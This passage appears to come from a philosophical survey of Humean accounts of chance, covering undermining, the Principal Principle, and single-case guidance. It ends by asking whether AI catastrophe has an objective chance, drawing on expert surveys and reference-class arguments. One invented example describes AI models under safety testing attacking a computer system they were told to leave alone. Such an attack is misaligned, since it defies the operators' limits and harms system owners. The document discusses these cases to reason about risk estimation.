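They also use this idea to revise Lewis's solution to the contradiction. They accept the New Principle but deny that the chance of F given T is zero. On their view, the chances don't incorporate the philosophical doctrine that chances summarise the mosaic. A person who believes both that doctrine and T can infer that F won't happen. She should then base her credence in F on the chance of F given that F doesn't happen, which is zero on any theory.

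The two solutions give the same numbers in the world of six cases. On Bhogal and Hicks's view, someone who knows T and believes that chance is frequency infers that exactly four cases succeed. She then uses the chance, given four successes, that exactly three of the first four cases succeed, which is again 8/15. Their view has the advantage that P no longer has to cover propositions about chance. But it requires a kind of possibility that includes metaphysical impossibilities, and they acknowledge that anyone who thinks metaphysical possibility is the widest kind will not accept this.

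### Is there a contradiction at all?

Vranas denies that Lewis faced a contradiction. Lewis claimed only that the mosaic determines the chances in worlds like ours. He allowed for other worlds, which may contain properties that don't belong to any point in space and time. In one of these, H and F could both be true, and something outside the mosaic might make T true as well. The combination of H, F and T is therefore false in every world like ours but not strictly impossible, so a reasonable person need not give it a credence of zero. Vranas says that most of the philosophers who had defended the contradiction in print, including Lewis, granted this point but thought the argument was easy to fix.

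One way to fix it is to add the proposition U, that F would undermine T. If U is true, it is necessarily true, because it describes all worlds like ours. If we should be certain of every necessary truth, we should be certain of U, which rules out H, F and T all being true.

Vranas replies that similar reasoning would lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose a coin has landed tails but you haven't looked. If "our world" names this exact course of events, then "the coin lands tails in our world" is also a necessary truth. By the same reasoning, you should be certain of it and so have no credence in heads. We therefore can't demand certainty about every necessary truth.

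But Vranas accepts that anyone who is certain of U should also be certain, given H and T, that F won't happen. To keep the original Principle, he suggests that it may be irrational to be certain of U. In the world of six cases, nobody could then both be certain that chance is frequency and work out the consequences. Vranas shows that Lewis's doctrine and the Principle don't formally contradict each other, but a Humean who is fully convinced of her own account still needs the New Principle or something like it.

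Roberts (2001), in *Undermining Undermined*, also argues that the contradiction is only apparent and that Humeans don't need to revise their view of chance. His defence is meant to work even for those who think the mosaic necessarily determines the chances. They can't use Vranas's defence, because it relies on worlds where the mosaic doesn't determine the chances.

### Keeping the Principle for small events

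On Hoefer's account, a proposition about which theory of chance is true has no chance, because it isn't the outcome of any set-up. But a run of 10 million heads does have a chance, which follows from the chance of heads on each toss. He therefore adds that chances should guide belief only about small parts of the mosaic, not about parts large enough to help determine what the chances are.

This is vague, but Lewis's quotient gives some idea of what counts as small. Four cases are a small part of a pattern of 10,002, but not of a pattern of six. Smallness has to be relative to the pattern that fixes the chance, because the lone bridge is a tiny part of the universe but its crossings make up the whole of that pattern. The restriction also suits the way people use chances, since they don't bet on how all the tritium in history will decay.

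Ismael, in *The Tension in Humeanism*, recommends hedging instead. If the theory of chance depends on the future, we are as ignorant of the theory as we are of the future. We should therefore average over the theories that might be true:

C(A) = the sum, over all the theories, of C(T) × P(A given T),

where P in each term stands for the chances according to that theory. An undermining future can then have some credence, because it is compatible with other theories that might be true.

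Bhogal and Hicks find it too strong to say that we could never rationally believe one theory of chance. Being unsure of T also isn't enough to avoid the contradiction, because the contradiction concerns credence in F on the supposition that T is true. Ismael's formula avoids it by using P(A given T), as the New Principle does. The average of unconditional chances that she gives in *Humean Disillusion* would still include the chance that T gives to F, although T and F can't both be true.

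Ismael points out that the same problem arises for laws. If laws summarise everything that happens, they partly summarise what people decide to do. Someone who knew the laws, and enough about the present, could work out which way she would walk home before she had decided. Lewis didn't think this threatened his view of laws. He thought that people are able to act in ways that would falsify what is in fact a law, though they never do. Ismael thinks he should have been equally calm about chance.

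Other philosophers have changed the account of chance itself. Dohrn (2021), in *Chance Debugged*, makes chance relative to the evidence available to an ideal observer at a particular place and time, so one event can have different chances from different perspectives. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, thinks a reductive account works much better if the universe constantly branches, as it does on Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. Chances are then the weights of the branches. People on a branch where every coin lands heads would be misled about the chances, but those outcomes wouldn't undermine the chances.

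Some authors, including John Halpin, have tried to avoid the contradiction by denying that laws and chances are real features of the world. Briggs (2009), in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, argues that such anti-realists face it too. *Generalizing the Problem of Humean Undermining* extends the difficulty to claims about what would have happened to ordinary objects. It argues that a solution using Loewer and Albert's Mentaculus works only if a Humean can identify the same object in different possible worlds, and that a Humean can't do this.

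### Learning the chances before history is over

In *Humean Disillusion*, Ismael still thinks that hedging removes the contradiction, but she now argues that it leaves Humeans unable to learn the chances. In a world of known size, each observation fills in part of the mosaic and reduces the number of ways the rest could go. But if the mosaic can always be extended, she argues, observation never brings us closer to knowing the whole pattern.

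Suppose you start by giving equal credence to every possible sequence of coin tosses, and then 900 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads. If there are only 1,200 tosses in all of history, at least 75% of them must land heads, and you should expect about 83%. If there are a million more tosses to come, you should expect about 50.04%, close to the 50% you expected before the first toss. As the number of future tosses grows without limit, the effect of the first thousand on the expected overall percentage approaches zero.

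The obvious response is to give more credence to orderly worlds, in which the future resembles the past. Ismael thinks Humeans aren't entitled to this, because they hold that any arrangement of local facts is possible and that no fact makes another follow. But someone can think every arrangement is possible without thinking them all equally probable. For a Humean, though, nothing in the world makes the orderly arrangements more probable, so the preference for them has to come from a view about reasonable credence. This is the ordinary problem of induction, and other accounts of chance face it too, since a coin's past behaviour is a guide to its propensities only if those propensities stay much the same.

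## Whether such a chance should guide belief about a single case

If a Humean learns the chance of an event that will happen only once, why should she be confident of it to exactly that degree? Lewis thought that anyone who claims to have found chance in the world must answer this question. He invited rivals to "posit all the primitive unHumean whatnots you like" (quoted in Hoefer), on the condition that they not call any of these things chance until they had shown that knowing about it could constrain rational credence.

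Schwarz asks us to imagine a propensity as a basic physical quantity, alongside mass and charge, that assigns numbers to possible outcomes, whatever actually happens. There could be several such quantities, each assigning different numbers. Why should credence follow one of them rather than another, or high numbers rather than low ones? We can't find out by inspecting the quantity, because physicists already assume the Principal Principle when they infer that outcomes which occur often must have a high chance.

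Lewis said little about how his own account met the condition, except that he could see it "dimly but well enough." Schwarz raises this question about Lewis's theory in *From Chance to Credence*. The probabilities in a best system are only numbers, included as part of a compromise between simplicity, strength and fit. A system fits better when it assigns high numbers to things that actually happen, so the numbers carry information about events. But it isn't obvious that a number chosen this way is the right degree of belief.

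### Betting at the chance many times

Hoefer tries to show that such a chance should guide belief about a single case. Suppose the chance of A in some set-up is 0.3, and the set-up occurs very many times. The best system would then contain this number only if it were close to a stable frequency, so A happens in about 30% of the set-up's occurrences, both overall and in most long stretches of history.

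Suppose someone repeatedly has to guess how often A will happen in the next 100 cases. A guess of 30% will usually be close, and the errors in either direction will roughly cancel out. A guess of 40% will usually be too high. If the outcomes are scattered like independent draws, 40% will be closer than 30% in only about 12% of stretches of 100 cases. No other fixed guess beats the chance, unless it is almost equal to it. A guess that changed to match each stretch would do better, but the guesser would have to know the outcomes in advance.

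Hoefer's conclusion is about what happens at most times and places in actual history. He avoids saying that the guesser will *probably* do well, because anyone reassured by that is already letting chance guide belief. People who define chance by an endless imaginary series of trials can't avoid that kind of claim. Chances defined this way are compatible with any results in the first million trials, so these people can say only that following the chances has a high chance of success.

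Strevens (1999), in *Objective Probability as a Guide to the World*, argued that no account of chance can justify the Principle. Hoefer discusses a proof about a betting game in the paper's appendix. A bookmaker sets the price of a ticket that pays £1 if A happens, and you decide whether to buy or sell. You go by the chance, 0.3, but A happens in 28% of cases. If the price is 40p, you sell and gain an average of 12p a ticket. If it is 29p, you buy and lose an average of 1p. You are sure to come out ahead if the frequency is closer to the chance than the price is.

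Strevens thought that nothing guarantees this, because a chance of 0.3 is compatible with any frequency in a finite run. He considered building the guarantee into the definition of chance, but objected that doing so would make it much harder to establish that any chances exist. Hoefer in effect accepts that definition, and thinks ordinary evidence about coins and dice is enough to show that such chances exist.

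That seems a fair answer to this objection. The gambler still faces the ordinary problem of induction, because she has to bet on stretches nobody has seen, and hers might be one of the exceptions. Hoefer grants that the Principle can't rule out bad luck.

### From many trials to one

People often have to judge only one case, as when two friends bet on a single roll of the dice. Hoefer thinks the credence that would be right for a series of trials is still right here. Having a credence of x throughout a series of n trials is the same as having a credence of x in each of them. If the whole series of credences is reasonable, he argues, its identical parts can't be unreasonable.

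He considers the worry that your next toss might be special. Perhaps you always start with heads up, and your coins tend to turn over an even number of times, so they land heads more than half the time. Someone who knows this should use the narrower chance, as with Mrs K's two chances of breast cancer, and everyone else can reasonably be 50% confident of heads.

An action that makes sense across many cases may not make sense in a single case. Suppose each house in a country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, at a cost of £200,000. An insurer who covers 100,000 houses for £300 each collects £30 million and can expect to pay out about £20 million. An individual who sells just one of these policies risks ruin for £300. Hoefer can reply that the insurer and the individual should have the same credence in a fire, and that they differ only in their ability to bear a loss. That is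 true, but it means we can't always judge a credence by asking whether it would be wise to bet on it.

The result also depends on how guesses are scored. Hoefer compares guesses by their distance from the actual proportion, which in a single trial is either 0 or 1. If A happens in 30% of trials, a guess of 0 is closer than a guess of 0.3 in 70% of them, and its average distance is 0.3, against 0.42 for the guess of 0.3. So the chance is the better guess over long runs, but if we score trials one at a time by the same standard, it is better to be certain that A won't happen.

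Squaring the distances reverses the result. The average is then 0.21 for a guess of 0.3 and 0.3 for a guess of 0. Small bets also favour the chance, since someone with credence 0 in A would sell, for almost nothing, tickets that pay £1 in 30% of cases. Some scores do favour the chance in individual trials as well as in long runs, but Hoefer has to choose one of them for his step to work.

Even then, the argument shows only that a credence of 0.3 does best on average across the trials. To apply that result to this trial, we have to treat the trial as a random draw from the whole series. *Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (2021) relies on a rule like this, called direct inference. If you know only that exactly 80% of As in the mosaic are Bs, you should be 80% confident that the next A you observe is a B. The As you have already observed change this figure slightly, but the change is too small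 to matter when the class of As is large.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argued that if you take the chance of A to be its frequency in an endless random series, it is incoherent for your credence that the next outcome is A to differ from that frequency. Strevens objected that they relied on a principle of indifference, which he regarded as a restricted version of the Principal Principle. Hoefer thinks Strevens mistook what they had assumed. But direct inference is open to a similar complaint, because it is a rule about rational credence, and no amount of long-run success implies it.

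According to *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025), some believers in basic chances hold that one should always bet at the chance, and that betting at the chance in the long run is just one application of this rule. A Humean who took that view could no longer use Hoefer's argument, which relies on the long run to support betting at the chance in single cases.

Direct inference about a coin toss rests on a modest assumption. Someone who knows that half of all tosses land heads, and who can't tell this toss from the others, would need an unusual reason to be 90% confident of heads. But the assumption requires other events of the same kind, which an unrepeatable historical event doesn't have.

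### Can accuracy do the work?

We can ask which credences are closest to the truth instead of asking about bets. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) describes a family of arguments that start from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to an ideal set of credences. Richard Pettigrew is most closely associated with this approach.

Suppose the chance of A is x, your credence in A is c, and we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance between your credence and the outcome. The inaccuracy you should expect, according to the chances, is

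x(1 − c)² + (1 − x)c² = (c − x)² + x(1 − x).

Suppose the chance of A is x and your credence in A is c. If we use the chance to calculate the expected inaccuracy of your credence, on a standard measure such as the Brier score, the result is smallest when c equals x. This favors matching your credence to the chance, even if A can happen only once. But because the expectation is calculated using the chance, the argument will persuade only someone who already lets chances guide her expectations. We could instead treat the chance as the ideal that credences should approach, but then we would need to explain why it should be the ideal.

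A Humean can avoid the circle when there are many cases. If A happens in a fraction f of them, replacing x with f gives the average inaccuracy that someone with credence c *actually* has. One can prefer a smaller error without already trusting chance. Since f is close to the chance when there are many cases, this gives a more exact version of Hoefer's argument. For a single case, however, f is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the least inaccurate credence is equal to f.

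### Spreading belief over possible histories

Schwarz gives another argument, which doesn't depend on bets or scores. He considers a world of ten coin tosses and a theory on which each toss independently has a ½ chance of heads. That theory is best only if exactly five tosses land heads and the order looks random. If we ignore the requirement about order, 252 histories qualify. Someone who knows that this theory is best, and who finds each of these histories equally credible, will be exactly 50% confident that the first toss lands heads, because half of the 252 begin that way.

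She will be about 22% confident that the first two tosses both land heads, since this happens in 56 of the histories. The New Principle requires this level of confidence, although the theory gives the outcome a 25% chance. Excluding orderly histories, such as strict alternation, leaves her confidence in heads on the first toss at 50%, because swapping heads and tails turns each orderly history into another orderly one.

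The derivation assumes that equally random-looking histories with the same number of heads deserve equal credence. Schwarz thinks this is plausible whatever the nature of chance. Anyone who shares Strevens's suspicion of indifference principles will question the assumption, but it is not stated in terms of chance.

Less symmetrical worlds are harder to handle. In the 2025 blog post *Are recalcitrant worlds less probable?*, Schwarz imagines coins of different weights, with heavier coins landing heads more often. To add numbers, suppose that light, medium and heavy coins have chances of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and that each kind is tossed ten times. In a history where the frequencies match the chances, they land heads 3, 5 and 7 times. In a recalcitrant history, they land heads 4, 5 and 7 times. These frequencies don't lie on a straight line, but a straight-line rule relating chance to weight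 may still be best, because fitting one extra head doesn't justify a more complicated rule.

According to that rule, any particular history of the first sort is 7/3 times as probable as any particular history of the second. The Principle therefore holds only if a reasonable person's starting credences in the two have exactly that ratio. Schwarz thinks we should favour regular worlds over irregular ones, but he admits that justifying the exact ratio would take much more. It would probably require that only one set of starting credences be rational.

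He prefers to give up the assumption that systems assign probabilities to entire histories. Chances would then apply only to more local matters, including a single toss or a single war, and the Principle would hold only approximately. He thinks his 2014 derivation would still work. But the derivation needs many possible arrangements of similar events. If an event has no counterparts, the only possibilities are that it happens and that it doesn't, and equal credence in those gives 50%, whatever probability the system assigns.

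### The wheel that lands on 00 too often

Hoefer's hardest case is a roulette wheel for which chance and frequency differ. Suppose the only 43-slot wheel ever built is spun 800 times, and the ball lands on 00 in 32 of those spins, or 1 in 25. A chance of 1/43 would lead us to expect about 19 hits. The chance is still 1/43, because of the wheel's symmetry and the behaviour of other wheels.

A result like this isn't far-fetched. The chance that a particular slot comes up at least 32 times in 800 spins is only about 0.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 43 slots does is about 11%. There is also good reason to keep the simpler number in the best system. On the Minimum Description Length measure, a special chance of 1/25 for 00 would shorten the record of the spins by about six bits, but naming the slot takes more than five bits and stating the new chance takes several more.

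Yet a gambler would have done better to follow the frequency than the chance. Someone who sold a ticket before every spin that paid £1 if 00 came up, at a price of £1 times the chance of 00, would have taken in £18.60 and paid out £32.

Hoefer replies that with so few spins, even the frequency may not be a reliable guide to shorter runs. He supposes that 12 of the 32 hits came in the last 90 spins, which leaves 20 for the first 710. The 800 spins make up 16 runs of 50. The chance, 1/43, is a closer guess than the overall frequency, 1/25, for any run with one hit or none. Nine of the first 14 runs could have one hit each, and the other five could share the remaining 11. The chance would then be the better guess for nine of the 16 runs, although the frequency is the better guess for all 800 spins together.

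He concedes that the frequency would also do better if we counted every possible way of choosing 50 spins. To this small extent, simple frequentism can justify the Principle better than his own account can. His original argument relied on the chance being close to a stable frequency, but when there are few cases, a best system doesn't guarantee that the frequency is stable or that the chance is close to it.

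He adds that the harm is limited, because the best system would adopt the frequency if the gap became too large over too many spins. Measured by squared distance, the harm here is very small. Someone who used 1/43 throughout would have an average inaccuracy of 0.0387, against 0.0384 for someone who used 1/25.

### One spin, or none

If the wheel spins only once, its own record doesn't support a credence of 1/43 that the ball will land on 00. The ball either lands there or it doesn't, so a credence of 1 or 0, whichever matched the outcome, would have been more accurate. Any support for 1/43 has to come from the record of the general rule about wheels.

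A rule for assigning chances can have a long record even if none of its cases repeats. Suppose a workshop builds 1,000 wheels, no two with the same proportion of red slots, and spins each one once. The rule says that each wheel's chance of landing on red equals its proportion of red slots. If the proportions average 40%, we should expect about 400 reds, and a gambler who bets on red at the odds the rule gives for each wheel should roughly break even. Hoefer's argument can therefore support a rule that covers many different one-off events, and the rule can then support a credence in each of them.

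Using such a chance to guide belief about a single case requires a further assumption, that the event is a fair sample of the events the rule covers. Hardly anyone would object to assuming this about another roulette wheel, but it is a lot to assume about the missile crisis, since Loewer and Albert's distribution could be right about ice and pencils but wrong about wars. If the distribution gives a war a 10% chance, we have much less reason to rely on that number than on a 10% chance for a roulette wheel.

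If nobody ever builds the wheel, no credence about its spins can succeed or fail. Its chances could still guide someone who is deciding whether to build it, because she doesn't yet know that she won't. She would rely on the same rule and assumption.

A chance also can't guide belief unless we have access to it. *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) cites Pettigrew's observation that the Principle refers to a quantity we may not have access to. Since nobody can calculate the chance of war that the Mentaculus implies, a historian can only average the possible chances, weighting each by her credence in it. The result depends on how she reads the evidence about Kennedy, Khrushchev and their officers, just as it would if she didn't believe in chances.

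### Making guidance part of the concept

Ned Hall thinks a believer in basic chances doesn't need to find a justification for letting chance guide belief. On his view, chances are an extra ingredient of reality, and it is a conceptual truth that knowing them constrains rational credence. We can't settle by reflection alone whether nature contains anything that fits the concept. The view is appealing for one-off events because a single event can have a basic chance without depending on other events.

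Hoefer answers that "assertion is not argument." Lewis's challenge still applies, now as the question of why we should think any basic quantity fits Hall's concept. Hall also suggests that the Principle might follow from general rules about starting credences, such as a rule that gives equal credence to different orders of the same results. Hoefer calls Hall's use of this rule a disguised application of the Principle.

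But Schwarz's derivation uses a similar rule, so Humeans can't object to such rules in general. Their advantage is that a Humean chance of ½ excludes histories in which nearly every toss lands heads, while a basic chance of ½ excludes no history. We can therefore infer much more from the rule when we combine it with a Humean chance, though this advantage disappears for an event with no counterparts.

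Philosophers of physics are no closer to agreement. *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) reports David Wallace's view that the step from chance to credence is hard to justify except in a universe that constantly branches. It also reports Wayne Myrvold's view that the Principle is about our beliefs about chances, and so could hold even if every chance were 0 or 1. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), which is mainly about quantum probability, argues that constraints on credence should come from stating an epistemic goal and showing how certain credences help achieve it. By that standard, Hall's appeal to conceptual truth isn't enough, but Hoefer's argument is at least of the right kind.

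### Can a summary explain what it summarises?

Suppose that about half of 1,000 coin tosses land heads, and someone explains this by saying each toss had a ½ chance of heads. On a Humean account, the chance is ½ partly because about half of all tosses land heads, so the explanation seems circular. Emery thinks that chances are precisely the probabilities that explain frequencies. If she is right, and probabilities that summarize frequencies can't explain them, then the probabilities Humeans call chances are not chances.

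Hoefer concedes that Humean chances don't explain events in the deepest sense, because the chances depend on the events. The mechanism of a coin toss provides some explanation, since it turns widely scattered starting speeds into roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, but chance doesn't explain the scatter itself.

Schwarz describes a bolder reply, that Humeanism is a "package deal" with its own accounts of explanation and causation. Humeans needn't accept an account on which laws and chances have to produce events. They can say that we explain an event by showing how it fits into a simple and far-reaching pattern. Loewer also distinguishes two kinds of explanation. The events make the chance what it is, much as bricks make up a wall, whereas the chance explains an event scientifically by connecting it with others. The circle arises only if we can join the two kinds into a single chain.

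Ismael argues that a chance can't guide belief about an event on which it depends too sensitively. Similarly, a chance that depends almost entirely on one event can hardly explain that event, because the explanation would be circular. The circularity is negligible for a single coin toss, which contributes almost nothing to the chance of heads, but it is most serious for all the tosses together. It is also negligible for a one-off event that gets its chance from a wide pattern.

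A summary can guide belief without explaining anything. If you know that 80% of the balls in an urn are white, you should be 80% confident that the next ball drawn at random is white, though the percentage doesn't explain why you drew that particular ball. The objection about explanation could affect guidance only through our reasons for extending a pattern to a new case. A Humean can point only to the unique wheel's resemblance to other wheels. A believer in propensities can add that the wheel has a power of its own, but has to infer that power from the same resemblance, because nobody can observe the power of a wheel that spins only once.

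## What the accounts say about the chance of AI catastrophe

A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would have no close counterpart in history, but people already argue about its probability. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the probability that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. People call such numbers "p(doom)", but "doom" can mean human extinction, a permanent loss of control over our future, or a disaster that most people survive. To compare what the accounts of chance imply, we need a single proposition that specifies a threshold of harm and a date.

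### The proposition and the survey figures

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). According to the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked the panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, dies within five years. This section considers the proposition that such a catastrophe happens by 2050.

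The Institute published the experts' median answers under two assumptions, slow and rapid AI progress. The Greek news site Insider.gr, summarising a Bloomberg article, gives the medians without either assumption.

| Group and assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
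| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, which a median doesn't show. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked them how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. The question has no end date and includes outcomes in which nobody dies, so its higher median doesn't conflict with the 2% in the table.

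Estimates are also higher when less harm counts as a catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) reports a study in which experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes over five years, assuming that nobody acts to reduce the risks. The study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

### What the answers measure

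These surveys measure credences. Wide variation in the answers doesn't show that the catastrophe lacks an objective chance. People who have never studied physics might guess anything from seconds to centuries for the half-life of tritium, though tritium has a definite half-life.

Agreement would not show that there is a chance either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models an earlier version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. For the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts, rather than making independent judgments. People who had all read the same poll might agree just as closely.

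Disagreement that persists after discussion suggests that the evidence is weak. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, and few of them changed their minds. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute gives median probabilities of 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters for an AI catastrophe by 2100, using the same 10% threshold. In 2026 the corresponding medians were 5% and 2.4%. The two panels may have included different sorts of experts, so the lower expert median isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried.

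Survey answers can also be hard to reconcile with each other. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Median answers to differently worded questions don't have to obey the mathematics of probability, as chances do.

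### If physics supplies the chance

On Lewis's account, the catastrophe has a chance strictly between 0 and 1 only if the fundamental laws are chancy and cover propositions of this kind. If the laws are deterministic, its chance is already 0 or 1. A forecaster could still reasonably have a credence of 2%, by being 98% confident that the chance is 0 and 2% confident that it is 1.

Even if the laws are chancy, a forecaster who answers 2% may not think that the chance is 2%. Suppose she is 96% confident that AI systems will be easy to control, which would make the chance 0.1%, and 4% confident that they will be very hard to control, which would make it 50%. Her credence in the catastrophe should be

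(0.96 × 0.001) + (0.04 × 0.5) = 0.021,

or about 2%, although she is certain that the chance isn't 2%. This is probably a common situation. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether anyone can build systems far more capable than people and keep them under control, and the answer may depend very little on luck.

On Loewer and Albert's account, an AI catastrophe by 2050 has a chance even if the laws are deterministic. That chance is the share, by volume, of the microstates allowed today that lead to the catastrophe by then, and nobody can calculate it.

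As with Khrushchev's private decision to withdraw the missiles, the chance depends on how much detail a macrostate includes. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers stored in computer memory. Anyone with access can copy them exactly, so there is a much stronger case for including them in the macrostate than for including the state of Khrushchev's brain. But developers can't reliably tell from these numbers how the model will behave in a new situation, so including them could move the chance a long way from 2% without anyone noticing.

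*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says that we can't access any "objective" probability of AI doom. Loewer and Albert could accept this, because on their account the probability exists even if we can't access it. On Hoefer's account, there may be no such probability.

### If a pattern has to supply it

On Hoefer's account, the catastrophe has a chance only if a stable pattern covers it. The Institute's questions about slow and rapid progress seem to be about conditional chances, which Hoefer treats as basic. But the rapid development of AI on Earth happens at most once, so conditioning on it doesn't supply a pattern.

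The relevant pattern might lie elsewhere in the mosaic. If a million other civilisations develop advanced AI and a steady 3% of them suffer catastrophes of this kind, a rule about civilisations might belong to the best system. Our chance of catastrophe would then be 3%, though we would have no way to discover it. But Hoefer wants chances to be usable by creatures like us, so he might leave such a rule out.

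A special science of technology could also supply a chance if it had simple rules that covered technological disasters. It has some promising regularities, such as the fairly steady fall in the cost of many technologies as people produce more of them. A rule about disasters is harder to find, and would depend heavily on the vocabulary used to state it. If we classify AI as a major new technology, alongside steam engines and electricity, we find no case in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. If we classify it as the arrival of a more capable competitor, we might look at what happened to other animals when humans spread, where the record is much worse. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither has a record of successful predictions about anything like AI.

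### The missing reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no suitable reference class exists for AI catastrophe. They recognise three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. A forecaster can infer it from similar past events, as a car insurer does, deduce it from a well-supported theory, or, if neither is possible, rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

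Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has a perfect reference class. Past tosses are a very reliable guide to the next coin toss, and past accidents are good enough for car insurance. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has suggested that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a reference class for AI catastrophe is much harder still to find. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but they think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

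Asteroids contrast with AI because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of much larger ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some assumptions about physics, help to show how large an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to destroy agriculture worldwide. A catastrophic impact could therefore have a fairly definite chance on Hoefer's account even if none ever happens during human history. As with Lewis's unobtainium, the rare case differs from the common ones mainly in the value of a variable.

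Narayanan and Kapoor make a point about evidence, and it doesn't follow that the catastrophe has no objective chance. Lewis, Loewer and Albert could agree with them completely and still hold that physics gives it one. Hoefer would find it harder to do both, because on his account a chance requires the same sort of pattern that would let an insurer estimate it.

### Four candidate patterns

Harford suggests that smaller losses can be a guide to larger risks. If the sizes of smaller AI disasters followed a regular curve, as Clauset thinks the sizes of wars do, we could extend the curve to a catastrophe, but there are too few on record to show such a curve. The Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave only a 62% probability that even one would happen by 2050.

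The extrapolation would also be enormous, since 800 million deaths is 16 million times as many as 50. Suppose the disasters follow a power law. If multiplying the number of deaths by 100 divides the frequency by 10, about one in 4,000 disasters with at least 50 deaths would reach 800 million. If it divides the frequency by 100, only one in 16 million would. We couldn't determine which curve to use from a handful of disasters.

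Pandemics have a longer record, and forecasters worry that AI could help someone engineer one. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, looked for years in the past century when a pandemic killed more than 0.0118% of the world's population, which is about a million people today. They found 12 such years but only four separate outbreaks. At four outbreaks a century, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is

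1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 = 33.5%.

Counting outbreaks is better than counting years because one pandemic can last several years. Treating the 12 years as 12 independent outbreaks would give a result of 72%. There is a usable pattern for pandemics that kill a million people, though four cases are very few and medicine has changed a great deal since the earliest. The AI catastrophe would have to kill more than 800 times as large a share of humanity, and none of the four outbreaks involved AI.

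Safety tests are much easier to repeat. Suppose, using invented figures, that testers put two AI models through the same simulated task many times, and that one model attacks a computer system it was told to leave alone in 30% of runs and the other in 6%. The testers can repeat these runs as often as they like under the same conditions, so 0.3 may well be a chance in Hoefer's sense. But it is only the chance that one model attacks in one simulated test. A catastrophe would require many further steps outside the laboratory, and the chances of most of those steps are unknown. The rate also differs fivefold between the two models, so neither figure may apply to the models of 2050, which don't exist yet.

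The forecasts could form a pattern too. Suppose that, over many years, about 2% of the events that an expert panel rates at 2% happen, and that these are scattered among the rest as if at random. "An event that the panel rates at 2%" might then be a set-up in Hoefer's sense, and the catastrophe would have a 2% chance if the panel gave it that rating.

Superforecasters might have an equally good record with the events they rate at about 0.9%. The catastrophe would then belong to two overlapping groups with different rates, as *Columbia*'s first flight did. Both records would consist mainly of ordinary events such as elections and price changes, and forecasters who are accurate about those may not be accurate about catastrophes. This is still the most promising of the four candidates, because anyone can test it by asking forecasters about increasingly unusual events and checking where their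 accuracy declines.

### Forecasts without a chance to match

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly defended the use of credences. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how reasonable people form and revise degrees of belief. That theory does allow credences about unique events. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify, not to such credences in principle.

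Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay, asked how anyone could be confident of that if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions. This is a fair criticism of the claim, but it doesn't make the forecasts any more reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 with a new preface, under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They say that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good and that their objection is specific to existential risk from AI. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and thinks its work is extremely valuable.

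A forecast can be useful without matching a chance. We can score it by comparing the credence with what happens, and the calculation doesn't mention chance at all. If the catastrophe hasn't happened by 2050, the experts' 2% will have a Brier score (the squared error) of 0.0004, and the superforecasters' 0.88% will score about 0.00008. If it has happened, both will score more than 0.96. (With human extinction, nobody would be left to keep score.)

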